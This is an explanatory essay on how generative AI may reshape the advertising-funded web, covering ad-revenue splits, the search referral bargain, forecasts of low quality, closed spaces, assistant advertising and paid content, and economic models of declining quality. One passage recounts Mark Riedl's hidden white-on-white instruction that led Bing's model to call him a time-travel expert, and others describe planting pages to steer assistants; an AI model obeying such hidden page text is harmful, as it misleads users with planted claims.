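# How generative AI could reshape the advertising-funded internet: low-quality equilibrium, closed spaces and the futures between

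## How advertising pays for the web, and where generative AI enters

The advertising-funded internet is the large part of the web that people read for free because advertisers pay to appear on its pages. News sites, recipe collections, product reviews and how-to pages commonly work this way. Most belong to the open web, the pages anyone can reach through a link or a search without logging in or paying. Generative AI is software trained on very large collections of existing material to produce text, images or video on request. It matters to the open web because it can answer questions that used to send readers to these pages, and can also write such pages itself.

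### From a search to a payment

Suppose a driver asks a search engine how to balance a car's wheels. The engine looks the question up in an index, a catalogue of web pages that the search company compiled beforehand with crawlers. A crawler is software that copies web pages, originally for a search index and now also for training AI models or composing AI answers. The driver sees a ranked list of links, often below advertisements that earn the search company money, and opens a page on a small car-repair site. That visit is a referral, a visit that comes through a link on another service.

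The site can only now earn anything. As the page loads, software offers each of its blank advertising spaces for sale through a sell-side platform, a company that auctions space on behalf of many sites. The offer describes the page, the size of the space and whatever the companies involved know about the reader, such as a rough location or a recent interest in tyres. Buy-side platforms, which act for advertisers, check the offer against their clients' instructions and send back bids, typically a fraction of a cent. The highest bid normally wins, and the advertisement appears before the driver has read the first line. This automated auctioning of space is called programmatic advertising. Large publishers also sell space by negotiated contract, but a small site usually has only the auction.

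The advertiser's money then travels back to the site, and each company on the way takes a cut. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), the trade body of large American advertisers, tracks these cuts from auction records. Its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) reports that about 73 cents of each dollar spent on web and mobile ads reached the seller of the space in the third quarter of 2025. Sell-side platforms kept 13 cents, and the other 14 went to buy-side platforms, audience data and other buying costs. These figures may overstate the seller's share, since they exclude agency fees and come from only 21 advertisers, all of them careful enough to audit their own spending. But the division looks stable. With television streaming included, intermediaries took 27.2% of spending in the second quarter of 2026, according to *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), a release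 from Fiducia, the technology company that helps produce the figures.

Of the seller's 73 cents, about 13 paid for advertisements that never came into view on the screen, and another 12 for advertisements whose visibility nobody could measure. After small deductions for fraud and for sites that exist only to carry advertising, 47 cents of the original dollar bought what the ANA counts as a proper advertisement.

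Small sites tend to sell their ad space through Google's AdSense. The site keeps 80% of what remains after the buying platform takes its fee (Google, *AdSense revenue share*). When the advertiser buys through Google Ads, that fee averages 15% of spending (Google, *Evolving how publishers monetize with AdSense*). The site therefore receives, on average, 68 cents of each dollar spent (0.80 × 0.85), and Google keeps the other 32 cents for handling both the buying and the selling.

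Google also runs AdX, a large exchange that auctions ad space. In 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized parts of this trade. She treated its lasting ability to take 20% of each AdX sale as a sign of monopoly power (Tech Policy Press, *Key Excerpts Judge Rules Google Monopolized Digital Advertising Tech*). In September 2026 she declined to make Google sell the exchange and changed the auction rules instead (PPC Land, *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*, 2026). Google, which also sends many sites their readers, will therefore keep taking a share of the ad revenue those readers bring in.

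### Copies in exchange for visits

The driver could find the car-repair site only because its owner had let a search company copy it. Site owners allow this because it brings them visitors. ProMarket, presenting research by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, describes the relationship as symbiotic and stable over two decades. In its account, search engines get a large and constantly renewed stock of material, and sites get traffic they can turn into advertising revenue, subscriptions, data about their readers and name recognition.

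No contract governs this exchange. A site can post a file asking crawlers to stay away, but most sites that want readers have never asked Google's to do so. Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over its AI answers and argued in February 2026 that the company had "shattered the longstanding bargain" on which the open internet rests. Google replied that it had never "promised to deliver" any visits, according to Penske's filing, as quoted by Search Engine Journal. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the suit that autumn, along with a similar one by the education company Chegg. Rao reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (2026) that Mehta noted the claims were based on an "expectation" and that there was no formal agreement. The exchange lasted for years because both sides profited from it, but a search company that can profit without sending visits has less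 reason to keep sending them.

Google had been changing the terms for websites long before generative AI, as Singh and Scott Morton (2025) describe in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*. Google at first put its advertisements clearly to one side of the results. In 2004 it let advertisers bid on a competitor's name, so the *Wall Street Journal* could buy the top position on a search for "Financial Times", and a newspaper had to pay for readers who were already looking for it. From 2006 Google placed boxes with direct answers above the links, and by 2013 its advertisements closely resembled ordinary results. It also gave prominence to its own shopping, flight and video services. These changes increased the number of zero-click searches, which end without the user opening any result. Singh and Scott Morton choose their history to support a legal case against Google, but it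 does show that sites already had little say when AI answers arrived. Google has held more than 80% of the search market since at least 2009, so sites that disliked the new terms had few alternatives.

One rough gauge of the exchange is the number of pages a company copies for each visitor it sends. News Media Alliance's *Wholesaling of Search Indexes* (2025) reports that Google once copied two pages per visitor and was copying 18 by mid-2025. For OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the number had risen from 250 to 1,500. The Alliance represents publishers and was arguing their side, and a rising ratio can mean that a company is copying more pages, sending fewer visitors, or both. Even so, the gap between Google and OpenAI is far too wide for these caveats to explain.

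Singh and Scott Morton's central complaint is that a publisher could not withhold its pages from Google's AI uses without giving up its visibility in search. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acted on the same concern in June 2026. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers withhold individual pages from its generative AI, and forbids Google from demoting them in ordinary results for doing so. The requirement does not guarantee that people will click through to publishers' sites. The CMA left open further measures to secure "a fair exchange of value".

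### Why advertisers pay and readers do not

Singh and Scott Morton point out that search companies could have charged subscriptions. The sites they led to could have done the same. Part of the reason neither became the norm is cultural. *Will AI Destroy the World Wide Web?*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, traces it to the anti-establishment mood of the 1960s and its slogan that "information wants to be free", which left advertising as the obvious source of money. Google's success then made the reliance on advertising hard to reverse.

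The economics of a single visit probably mattered as much. A site that earns $10 from advertising for every thousand visits earns one cent a visit. The driver with the unbalanced wheels might well think the advice worth a cent, but the fixed fee on an ordinary card payment is many times larger. Having to decide whether to pay an unfamiliar site for an unread page is a bigger obstacle still, and the next link down is free. An advertiser can pay the cent without the reader having to decide anything, and can pay for millions of such visits through one account. Subscriptions suit a publication that the same person reads every week, but much of the open web consists of pages that a stranger needs only once.

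Advertising therefore keeps pages open to people who would never have paid. It also ties a site's income to the number of visits, and only loosely to how much its pages help readers.

### What a page has to earn

Whether a page pays for itself depends on its cost and on the site's revenue per thousand visits, which is what the site earns from advertising for every 1,000 visits. The break-even point is

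visits needed = 1,000 × cost of the page ÷ revenue per thousand visits.

As an illustration, if a site earns $10 in advertising per thousand visits, an article that cost $200 in a writer's and an editor's time needs 20,000 visits to break even. A page whose text comes mostly from a generative model might cost 10 cents, in which case it needs 10 visits.

The $10 is a plausible rate. According to the ANA, advertisers paid $5.43 per thousand advertisements on web and mobile in late 2025. A site that kept 73% of that would get just under $4, so two or three advertisements on a page would bring in about $10 per thousand visits. The 10 cents makes machine-generated pages look more profitable than they are, because it leaves out hosting, the work of running a site and the risk that a search engine will refuse to list the page.

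In this example, the two businesses need the same audience per dollar spent. The $200 that pays for one article would pay for 2,000 machine-made pages, and either way the publisher needs 20,000 visits. The article has to attract 20,000 people who want the same thing, while each machine-made page can answer a question that only ten people will ever ask. The producer of those pages also doesn't need to guess which of them will draw visitors, since a few popular ones can make up for the rest.

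A general fall in visits does not by itself favour the machine-made page, either. If visits to every page fell by 40%, an article that used to draw 30,000 visits would draw 18,000, and its $100 profit would become a $20 loss. A machine-made page that used to draw 15 visits would draw nine, and its five-cent profit would become a one-cent loss. But the article's publisher would have to decide whether to keep employing a writer, while the producer of the machine-made page could try another thousand topics the same day.

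### Four points of contact

Generative AI touches this system in four places, and the effects on a site's income differ.

Generative AI reduces visits to websites. Search engines can show an AI answer, which is text that a generative model writes in reply to a question, above the list of links or in place of it. Google puts one, called an AI Overview, at the top of many ordinary results pages. Its separate AI Mode is a conversational search in which the AI answer is the main result. People can also skip the search engine and ask an AI assistant, a conversational product such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Browsers can offer summaries too, and Axios' *AI leaves web in the lurch* (2025) describes an experimental Firefox tool that summarized a page when the user hovered over a link to it. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, less traffic means fewer advertisements shown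 and less revenue for whoever made the content. Researchers including Agarwal and Sen have measured the loss of clicks.

The *Communications of the ACM* column treats a knock-on effect as the deeper threat. People who no longer get visitors lose their motive to publish, yet public pages are a major source of the models' training text. The AI answer about wheel balancing depends on somebody having written about wheel balancing. Existing pages may be enough for well-worn subjects for a long time, but someone has to keep writing about news, prices or a car that came out last month.

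Generative AI makes pages cheaper to produce, as in the 10-cent example. Any site can save money this way, including the car-repair site, which might use a model to draft an article that its mechanic then corrects. Cheaper pages need not be worse, but a site can now profitably publish a page that no person has checked, on a subject where a checked page would never have earned back its cost. The *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) from ANA, an advertisers' association, lists "AI slop" as a growing type among sites that exist mainly to carry advertising.

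The third change is that some visits are now made by AI agents, which are AI systems that visit websites and act on a person's behalf. An agent asked to find a garage that can balance four wheels on Saturday might open a dozen pages, but the advertisements on them would not persuade it to buy tyres. In May 2026 Google announced that it was building agents further into its search engine. Advertisers regard automated visits as invalid traffic and try not to pay for them, so the site bears the cost of serving the page and earns nothing. This is a bigger problem for a site that explains how wheels work, and has only its readers' attention to sell, than for a garage that takes bookings and may welcome an agent that makes one. Invalid traffic took only 0.1% of spending in Fiducia's figures for the second quarter of 2026, but that number covers only what large advertisers paid for automated visits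 that their checks detected, so it does not show how many agents visited sites without anyone paying.

Finally, the assistant can show advertisements itself. A tyre company that once bid for a space on the car-repair site can pay to appear in or beside the AI answer about wheels. On the open web, the site would have kept around 70 cents of each dollar. Inside an assistant, the operator takes the money, and the sites whose pages informed the answer get a share only if the operator has agreed to give them one. This weakens one step in the *Communications of the ACM* argument, that advertisers will lose their reason to pay for Google's advertisements once people stop visiting web pages. Advertisers want customers and can follow them into the assistant, so advertising as a whole could do well while the sites it used to fund lose that income.

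### Low-quality equilibrium and fragmentation

A low-quality equilibrium is a state in which most content is poor and no reader, producer, advertiser or platform would gain by changing course alone. A web full of bad pages is not in such an equilibrium if a publisher could still make money by offering good ones, because some publisher will eventually do so.

The break-even example shows how the web could get stuck at low quality. Suppose readers cannot tell a careful page from a careless one until they open it, and each visit earns a cent either way. A producer who spends $200 on care attracts no more visits than one who spends 10 cents, and loses money. A reader who wants only good pages has to spend time finding them. An advertiser who pays extra for space on careful pages reaches the same people. A search company could sort pages by quality, but it would bear the cost and might gain little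 if its users have nowhere better to go. Everyone might prefer a higher-quality web and still have no reason to act first. Whether the web settles at low quality depends on how far these assumptions hold, and each can fail. For instance, readers remember the names of sites, and some advertisers pay to avoid appearing beside poor content.

Fragmentation is the movement of content and conversation from the open web into closed spaces. A closed space is a site, group or channel that requires payment, login, invitation or proof of being human. The term applies whatever the quality of the material. A newspaper that puts its articles behind a subscription adds to fragmentation, as does a hobby forum that moves to an invitation-only chat group. A site that goes out of business does not add to it, since its content has not moved anywhere. A site that blocks crawlers but lets any person read without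 a check is still part of the open web.

The two outcomes can occur together because they can affect different material, and each can reinforce the other. A writer with 400 subscribers paying $5 a month earns $2,000 before fees, enough to fund ten of the $200 articles. Funding them through advertising would take 200,000 visits a month. If visits become scarce, this writer can switch to subscriptions, but the producer of 10-cent pages cannot, because hardly anyone would subscribe to them. As the better material moves behind paywalls, the average quality of what is still free falls, and readers who can afford it have more reason to subscribe to writers they trust. Readers who cannot pay, or who need a page only once, are left with the free material.

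Either outcome can happen without the other. Writers may prefer paying subscribers even if the open web is doing well. If too few readers are willing to pay for what they used to get free, the open web may decline without much movement into closed spaces.

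## The futures that writers, publishers and the public expect

Writers predicted both a low-quality web and a retreat into closed spaces years before anyone could measure how AI answers affect websites. Others have since added two more futures, one in which advertising-funded assistants control what people see and one in which AI companies pay for the material they use. Several of these forecasters would profit if their predictions came true.

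Most recent forecasts start from a fear that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, described at a Financial Times conference in November 2025. If large language models read all the pages and people only question the models, he said, "the whole ad-based business model of the web starts to fall apart". He wants something else to replace the ad model, according to MediaPost's *Tim Berners-Lee Warns AI May Make Web's Ad Model 'Fall Apart'*. He has a business interest in a different kind of web as a director of Inrupt, a company that builds tools for people to control their own data, according to Fudzilla's *Sir Tim Berners-Lee says AI could tear the web's ad economy apart* (2025).

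His condition is extreme, because models would read every page and people would read none. If people still opened a third of the pages they open now, advertising might still pay for roughly a third as much, though that would depend heavily on which pages they opened. MediaPost presents the warning alongside an industry estimate of $398 billion in advertising revenue for the year. Much of that money goes to search engines and social networks, which can keep selling advertisements after people stop visiting other sites.

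In July 2025 *The Economist* warned of a "tragedy of the commons", in a leader quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025). The term describes people ruining a shared resource because each gains by taking more and nobody gains by restoring it. The comparison is inexact because copying a page doesn't use it up as grazing uses up a pasture, but the motive to write new pages could run out.

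### A web that settles at low quality

Judith Donath and Bruce Schneier, in *It's the End of the Web as We Know It* (2024), trace the decline to search engines, which have to estimate quality from proxies that people learn to fake. When early search engines relied on keywords, scammers hid keywords where readers could not see them. When Google began counting links from other sites, scammers built networks of sites that linked to one another. Honest writers also adapted, padding their work after a rumour that Google rewarded time spent on a page. This may be why so many online recipes begin with pages of reminiscence.

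Donath and Schneier expect this contest to move to AI answers, and companies and politicians to hire specialists to get their brands and opinions into them. In 2023 the computer scientist Mark Riedl put a line on his website, in white text on a white background, telling Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Bing's model soon described him as one, though it later stopped.

They go on to argue that AI answers keep people away from the pages those answers draw on, so writers lose pay and audience. In their account, machine-written sites meant to influence other machines multiply and, as audiences dwindle, drive good writing out of the market. Later models get worse because they have less human writing to learn from.

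The weakest step is the claim that bad sites drive out good ones while audiences are shrinking, because a machine-made site funded by advertising needs visitors too. The claim is more convincing for sites with other funding. A company that wants assistants to recommend its headlights can pay for a hundred pages about headlights that no person will ever open. Those pages would stay online even if a collapse in advertising closed the car-repair site, and a model searching for advice on headlights would find them.

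The designer Maggie Appleton, in *The Dark Forest and Generative AI*, an essay from January 2023, starts from the cost of production. She predicted that marketers would publish dull but coherent articles for every phrase that anybody might search for. In a talk that April, Appleton (2023) put the price of ChatGPT's output at $0.002 for roughly a thousand words, which makes a hundred articles of that length cost about 20 cents. (The transcript gives two cents, a slip.)

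She worried more about material that passes for one person's work than about crude spam. In her example, an author hands his book to an AI agent, which turns it into tweets, newsletters, videos and podcast episodes, slowly enough that no moderator becomes suspicious. By her rough guess, 1% of people used to have the time and energy for that much self-promotion, and now 99% could do it. A lobby group could run a thousand such agents, each with its own name and website. Filters that flag accounts for posting too much would miss all of them.

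But Appleton did not predict permanent decline. She thought filters would need a few years to catch up, and that models would help people who struggle to write and push the best writers towards more original work. She worked at Elicit, which makes research tools from language models. The tools she urged others to build resemble Elicit's, so she has an interest here.

In a low-quality equilibrium the web stays bad, so a flood that filters eventually hold back doesn't count as one. Neither essay tries to show that this would happen, though economists have built formal models in which it does.

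### A retreat into closed spaces

The idea that people would withdraw from the open web is older than ChatGPT. Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, described it in *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*, an essay that Metalabel, which publishes a collection on the theme, dates to 19 May 2019. He borrowed an image from the novelist Liu Cixin, of a forest that is silent at night because the animals are hiding from predators. Strickler thought advertisements, tracking, trolling and hype were similarly driving people into newsletters, podcasts, private Instagram accounts and invitation-only message boards, where they knew who was listening and a bad joke did little harm.

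His dark forest includes some public spaces. Anyone can listen to most podcasts, and many newsletters also appear on a public web page, so counting them all as closed would overstate how much of the web has closed.

Five days later, in *The Extended Internet Universe*, Venkatesh Rao gave the name "cozyweb" to the place people were retreating to. People there copy text, images and screenshots from one chat or email to another, whereas on the public web they follow links from page to page. Most of this material has no address to link to, search engines can't find it, and much of it eventually disappears. Rao thought these groups had better tools for keeping people out than for connecting with one another.

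Rao also proposed a rule that online material can have any two of three qualities, but not all three: free, open to the public and good. If he is right, writers will have to charge for good work or restrict who can read it. He was moving two of his newsletters to Substack, a service for paid newsletters, and called the move a bet against the advertising-funded internet. Wikipedia is an obvious counterexample, but it relies on volunteers and donations, which few sites can attract on that scale.

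Generative AI gives people a new reason to leave the open web because it makes them doubt that anyone is there. Appleton expected readers to treat every stranger online as a machine until proved otherwise. People would try to prove they were human with fresh slang, obscure references or writing in Welsh, but she thought these would work only for a while. Meeting in person and then vouching for one another would be more lasting proof. This would shut out many carers, disabled people and people in remote places, for whom the open web had been a way to take part.

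Donath and Schneier stress that many people publish because they want other people to read them, and that having a model digest their work is no substitute, even if they are paid for it. Such writers would keep writing, but for small audiences in closed spaces that AI companies' crawlers can't reach. In this account, their departure both fragments the web and lowers its quality, since the writers who leave are the ones whose pages matter most to the open web.

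Strickler had doubts about leaving. He had deleted his social apps and felt better for it, but he pointed out that the big public platforms would keep nearly all their influence over the people who stayed, while those who left would lose their own influence. Retreating can therefore benefit each person who does it while leaving public debate to the people they wanted to avoid.

Rao's later *Dead Forest Theory*, from a part of his newsletter that he labels AI-assisted, takes the idea further. He argues that closed groups have developed so much history and private vocabulary that outsiders could no longer follow them even if they got in. Meanwhile, AI models keep recycling an older public web. Each departure makes the public web less worth staying on, which prompts the next. He compares the groups to black holes, and most of his case that the retreat is irreversible rests on that comparison.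 But people are less trapped than light in a black hole, because they belong to several groups at once, and Rao himself says that books, talks and screenshots still get out. He blames the retreat into closed groups on social media, surveillance and political conflict, and is firm that AI did not cause it.

wrecka.ge's *Against the Dark Forest* calls the theory a product of "mostly insidery tech thinking". The theory describes the anxiety of people whose income depends on how they come across online. Someone who only used the web to look up recipes had much less to hide from, and might keep using it as before.

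### Assistants that live on advertising

Running AI systems is expensive, which gives their owners a strong reason to put advertisements in their assistants. In *The AI industry is about to relearn every lesson*, an August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, Cornelius Witt cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI will require about $7.6 trillion of investment over five years.

Once tyre companies can buy a place in the assistant's reply, they have less need to advertise on the car-repair site. If the site closes, people have fewer places to check what the assistant told them. In the end, a few companies choose both the information and the advertisements that most people see.

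Appleton imagined a gentler form of this in 2023. She expected browsers or operating systems to come with personal models that filter the web for their users, until looking at the "raw web" without one seemed absurd. These models would find sources and check claims on the reader's behalf. But if advertisers pay for the filter, its owner has a reason to let some of their claims through, and a reader who never looks at the raw web could not easily notice.

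In this future, the optimizers that Donath and Schneier describe would compete with the assistant's owner for advertisers' money. A tyre company can pay the owner for an advertisement, or it can pay an optimizer to plant favourable pages for the model to find. The owner earns nothing from the planted pages, so it has a reason to fight them. Owners that sell advertisers influence over their assistants could therefore also make those assistants harder for outsiders to manipulate.

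How much power AI assistants have as gatekeepers depends on whether people can go elsewhere. Witt warns that advertising in AI products is repeating the mistakes of the ad-blocking wars, when web users installed software to strip advertisements out of pages. If a good assistant without advertisements is cheap, providers of the others can't impose much on their users. They can impose more if the only good assistants carry advertisements, or if an assistant knows so much about its user that switching is a nuisance.

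### AI companies that pay for content

The most detailed forecasts of payment come from Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites. He has described three possible outcomes. In the bleakest, the media and research institutions "starve to death and die" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Cloudflare CEO warns of a 'Black Mirror' outcome*). He thinks this is "pretty unlikely" because people are creative and journalists' work still has value (PPC Land, *Cloudflare CEO predicts three outcomes for web's AI future*).

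Prince's second outcome is patronage, in which five or so AI companies would each employ the journalists and researchers they need. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes his remark that there would be "a conservative one, a liberal one". Prince likens the companies to the Medici, the banking family that paid for much of the art of Renaissance Florence. OpenAI's Sam Altman might run a version of the Associated Press, or buy a research firm such as Gartner. Writers would still have jobs, but they would work directly for a handful of owners instead of for independent publishers. Prince has called this future "frighteningly likely" (Gizmodo's *Cloudflare CEO's 'Frighteningly Likely' Forecast for How AI Will Ruin the Internet*).

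Prince is working towards a market in which AI companies pay websites for their content. *Content Independence Day* (2025), which he wrote for Cloudflare, announced that the company would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid, and that a marketplace would follow. The plan depends on many sites blocking crawlers at once, because an AI company has no reason to pay for pages it can take for free. If enough sites block its crawler, the company has to bargain or do without their pages. Prince told Fortune (2025) that people would go on reading for free while "bots pay a lot". Fortune observed that much of this relied on best-case scenarios.

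*Cloudflare's 2025 Annual Founders' Letter* (Prince and Zatlyn, 2025) sketches a way for AI companies to pay creators. Each company would put a number of dollars per monthly user into a common pool, drawn from its subscription and advertising revenue. The pool would pay creators according to how much their work fills gaps in the models' knowledge. AI companies could also tell writers which subjects users keep asking about without getting a good answer.

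The letter doesn't specify how many dollars, and the number of articles the money could fund depends on that amount. Cloudflare counts 2.5 billion regular users of generative AI. One dollar a month for each user would raise $30 billion a year, enough for 150 million of the $200 articles in the earlier example, while one cent a month would pay for 1.5 million.

Paying for information that fills gaps in what a model has would favour the car-repair site if its mechanic knew something that nobody had written down. It would do less for a second reporter who checks the first reporter's story, since the model already has that story. According to Lichtenberg, Prince has complained that leading newspapers such as the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* are much alike. Some of that overlap is waste, but some helps newspapers catch one another's mistakes. Invented facts could also seem to fill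 gaps, so somebody would have to check the information before paying for it.

The market and the patronage system are more alike than Prince's names for them suggest. In both, AI companies provide the money and have a say in which subjects are worth writing about, but the market has more buyers. A writer with thirty possible customers can turn down or offend one more safely than a writer with two. Prince and Zatlyn want many AI companies of all sizes, but a blocking tool cannot create them.

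Cloudflare would profit from the market it predicts, because it sells tools for blocking crawlers and plans to run the marketplace where websites and AI companies trade. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a review on Cloudflare's own blog, that more than 20% of the web sits behind the company's network and nearly 80% of leading AI companies are customers. The Decoder, a news site about AI, adds that Cloudflare's main business depends on websites continuing to exist.

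That makes the review's caution more believable. Weiss and colleagues say that a licensing market has emerged, and count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. But they concede that licensing is "unlikely to fully replace" what publishers have lost, that each deal is still negotiated separately, and that there is no settled way to value content. Google is a further obstacle because it uses one crawler for both search and AI.

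Small sites have the most reason to doubt the licensing plan. Battelle (2025), in *Two Approaches to Saving The Web. Only One Works*, calls licensing the "biz dev solution", an arrangement between big platforms and large media companies. Battelle worked in advertising for independent publishers for two decades, so he has a stake in their survival. Donath and Schneier say that licensing payments don't scale.

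### Whether the web would be better without advertising

Some people would welcome the loss of the advertising model, or at least see a use for the crisis. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, urged people at the same conference where Berners-Lee spoke not to "let a good crisis go to waste". Prince and Zatlyn argue that because advertising pays for traffic, which is a poor measure of value, publishers learned to write headlines that make people angry. Without that incentive, the web might provoke less anger. Strickler had already put advertisements first on his list of things driving people away, and Rao thought they kept manipulative free content going indefinitely.

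The complaint about traffic is fair, but it doesn't show that the web would improve if traffic fell. Fewer visits would take money from careful publishers as well as those that sell outrage, and whether the web improves depends on who pays next and what they pay for. Subscriptions reward writers whom readers trust, but exclude readers who can't pay. A payment pool run by AI companies rewards material that their models lack. A sponsor with a product or a cause will pay for pages however few visits they get, and may well be a worse source of funding than an advertiser.

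The strongest argument against Prince and Zatlyn's optimism is their own explanation of why Cloudflare never built an ad blocker, despite many requests. They say advertisements were "the only micropayment system that has worked at scale" for keeping the web open and paying the people who create its content. The replacement they propose would have to do the same for millions of small sites, but so far most deals have gone to large ones.

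### How much weight the forecasts can bear

A forecast can sound likely because each of its steps does. But if it needs five things to happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole forecast has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). None of these authors gives probabilities for the steps, and few give dates, so their forecasts are very hard to prove wrong.

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they read one another. Rao was answering Strickler, and Appleton built on both. Prince's three outcomes have appeared in *Fortune*, Gizmodo, PPC Land and elsewhere, but they all come from him.

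At the *Fortune* panel where Prince spoke of the Medici, Janice Min of Ankler Media recalled that Meta and Google had also once offered publishers deals and later withdrawn them. Neil Vogel, who runs the publisher of *People*, praised OpenAI, with which he has a contract, and called Google a "bad actor". Weiss and colleagues report that many publishers are preparing for "Google Zero", a web where search sends them almost no visitors.

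Surveys can measure how common such expectations are, but not whether they are correct. An editor knows how many visits the site lost last year but can only guess what Google will do next year. Editors may also act on their expectations. An editor who expects search traffic to vanish has good reason to put up a paywall now, and if enough editors do so, readers will find fewer free pages whether or not the traffic would have vanished. Members of the public can say that they would pay for news or avoid an assistant with advertisements, but saying so does not commit them to doing it.

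### Signs to look for

A drop in visits from search would be consistent with all of these futures, so it isn't enough to show which one is happening. More useful signs are who gets the money those visits used to bring in, and where the people who wrote for those visitors go.

| Future | Signs that it is coming | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality web | Careful free sites close while cheap pages on the same subjects keep their readers; advertisers pay the same for both | Filters catch up; readers go directly to sites they know |
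| Closed spaces | Forums and writers move behind logins, invitations or payment; searches stop finding recent first-hand advice | Groups keep publishing what they learn; new public forums attract members |
| Advertising-funded assistants | Advertisers move their budgets from websites to assistants; people buy things without leaving the conversation | Users switch to assistants without advertisements; advertisers see poor results |
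| Market for content | Many AI companies pay, small sites get regular income, and prices become public | Only large publishers get deals, or AI companies let the deals lapse |
| Patronage | AI companies hire reporters or buy news agencies and research firms | Independent publishers can sell the same material to several buyers |

Some signs are ambiguous. A newspaper might put up a paywall because search sends it fewer readers, because it wants to keep crawlers out, or because subscriptions were already its better business. The 50 licensing agreements could be the start of a market, but if they remain limited to the largest publishers, they would look more like patronage, and the open web outside them could still decline.

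A single measurement of any sign is also weak evidence of a trend. Weiss and colleagues estimate that for each hour people spend looking for information online, they spend only 15 minutes on the open web. To know whether assistants are taking over, researchers would need the same measurement from several earlier years and some idea of where people spent the other 45 minutes.

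## Economic models in which quality falls

Donath and Schneier's prediction that bad sites will drive out good ones has an older and more exact counterpart in economics. In 1970 George Akerlof pointed out that the seller of a used car knows whether it is sound, while the buyer usually doesn't. Suppose a sound car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and its owner won't sell for less than $8,000. A bad car is worth $4,000 to a buyer and its owner would take $3,000. If half the cars are sound and buyers can't tell which, a buyer will pay at most the average value, $7,000, so owners of sound cars keep them. Buyers realise this and offer no more than $4,000. Only bad cars are sold, even though both sides would have gained from the sale of a sound car at $9,000.

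Most pages on the open web have no price that could fall in this way. A page earns its income when readers visit, before they can judge it, so making it carefully raises its cost without raising its income. The argument weakens wherever people can judge before they commit, as car buyers can with a warranty or a mechanic's inspection and readers can when they recognize a website's name.

Quality can also fall when everyone can judge it. In the model in *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026), the best publishers are the first to block AI crawlers, because they earn more from subscriptions and licences than weaker publishers do, while blocking crawlers costs every publisher the same. Helping readers judge quality would not stop this. However, the decline is in the material that AI companies can copy, and people may still have free access to the pages that crawlers can't reach.

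### A model of news that earns by the visit

*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) applies the economics of markets where some people know more than others to news producers funded by advertising. In the model, many small producers each decide how much true and false content to publish, and readers pay nothing. Some readers are informed, meaning they recognise every falsehood without effort and ignore it. The rest are uninformed and cannot tell true content from false.

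Both groups read more when there is more new content that they value, but with diminishing returns. An exponent σ, between 0 and 1, controls this. At σ = 0.5, doubling the output raises reading time by only 41%. Each group divides its time among producers according to how much they publish. If one producer publishes t truthful and f false items, and all producers together publish T and F, then

revenue = (1 − λ) × [A × t × T^(σ−1) + B × (t + f) × (T + F)^(σ−1)].

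A is the demand from informed readers, calculated as their share of the population multiplied by how much they value new content. B is the same for uninformed readers. Platforms and AI answers take a share λ of reading time, and the producers' own sites get the remaining 1 − λ. A truthful item earns money from both groups, while a false one earns money only from uninformed readers.

Falsehood has the advantage of being cheaper:

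cost = (c ÷ ε) × (t + θf)^ε.

Here c is the general level of costs, and θ, also between 0 and 1, is the cost of a false item relative to a truthful one. Since ε is greater than 1, each extra item costs more than the one before.

Suppose that nobody is publishing falsehoods yet. For the cost of one truthful item, which earns A + B, a producer could make 1/θ false ones, which would earn B/θ. Truth is the better business if A + B is larger than B/θ, or

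A ÷ B > (1 − θ) ÷ θ.

When this condition holds, everyone publishes only the truth. If the two groups want new content equally strongly, the condition is that the informed share of readers plus θ must exceed 1. More than 40% of readers must then be informed if a false story costs 60% as much as a true one, and more than 90% if it costs 10% as much.

If the condition fails, truth doesn't disappear. As truthful items become scarce, informed readers crowd onto the few that are left and each of them earns more. Producers keep switching to falsehood only until a dollar spent on either brings the same return. The false share of new content settles at

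1 − [(A ÷ B) × θ ÷ (1 − θ)]^(1/(1−σ)).

This can change sharply. For example, suppose A and B are equal, σ = 0.5 and ε = 2, with everything else held fixed.

| Cost of a false item relative to a truthful one (θ) | False share of new content | Truthful output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.45 | 33% | 82 | 123 |
| 0.4 | 56% | 68 | 152 |
| 0.3 | 82% | 45 | 247 |

Making falsehood cheaper has no effect until θ falls to 0.5, after which the mix of true and false content changes quickly. At 0.3, readers have two and a half times as much new content as before, but less than half as much new content that is true. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured θ for the web.

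The effect of losing visits is different. When there is only truthful content, its total output is

T = [(1 − λ) × (A + B) ÷ c]^(1/(ε−σ)).

With the same σ and ε, halving λ, the share of reading time that goes to producers' own sites, multiplies output by 0.5^(2/3), a fall of 37%. But λ does not appear in the condition for a truth-only web or in the formula for the false share, so AI answers that keep readers away cut true and false output in the same proportion. As in the earlier break-even example, a general fall in visits shrinks the web without favouring careless pages. In this model, the false share rises only if AI makes falsehood relatively cheaper to produce or harder to spot.

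Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think AI makes falsehood relatively cheaper to produce, and they point to AI-generated "news" sites and clickbait images. That seems right for invented stories, which need no reporting. But θ is a ratio, so it doesn't change if a model halves both the cost of checking a repair guide and the cost of making one up. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are less sure whether AI will make falsehood harder to spot, because readers can also use AI to check what they read. They presume that deceivers are ahead of readers for now, partly because people don't verify everything they see.

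### Readers who check and producers with names to lose

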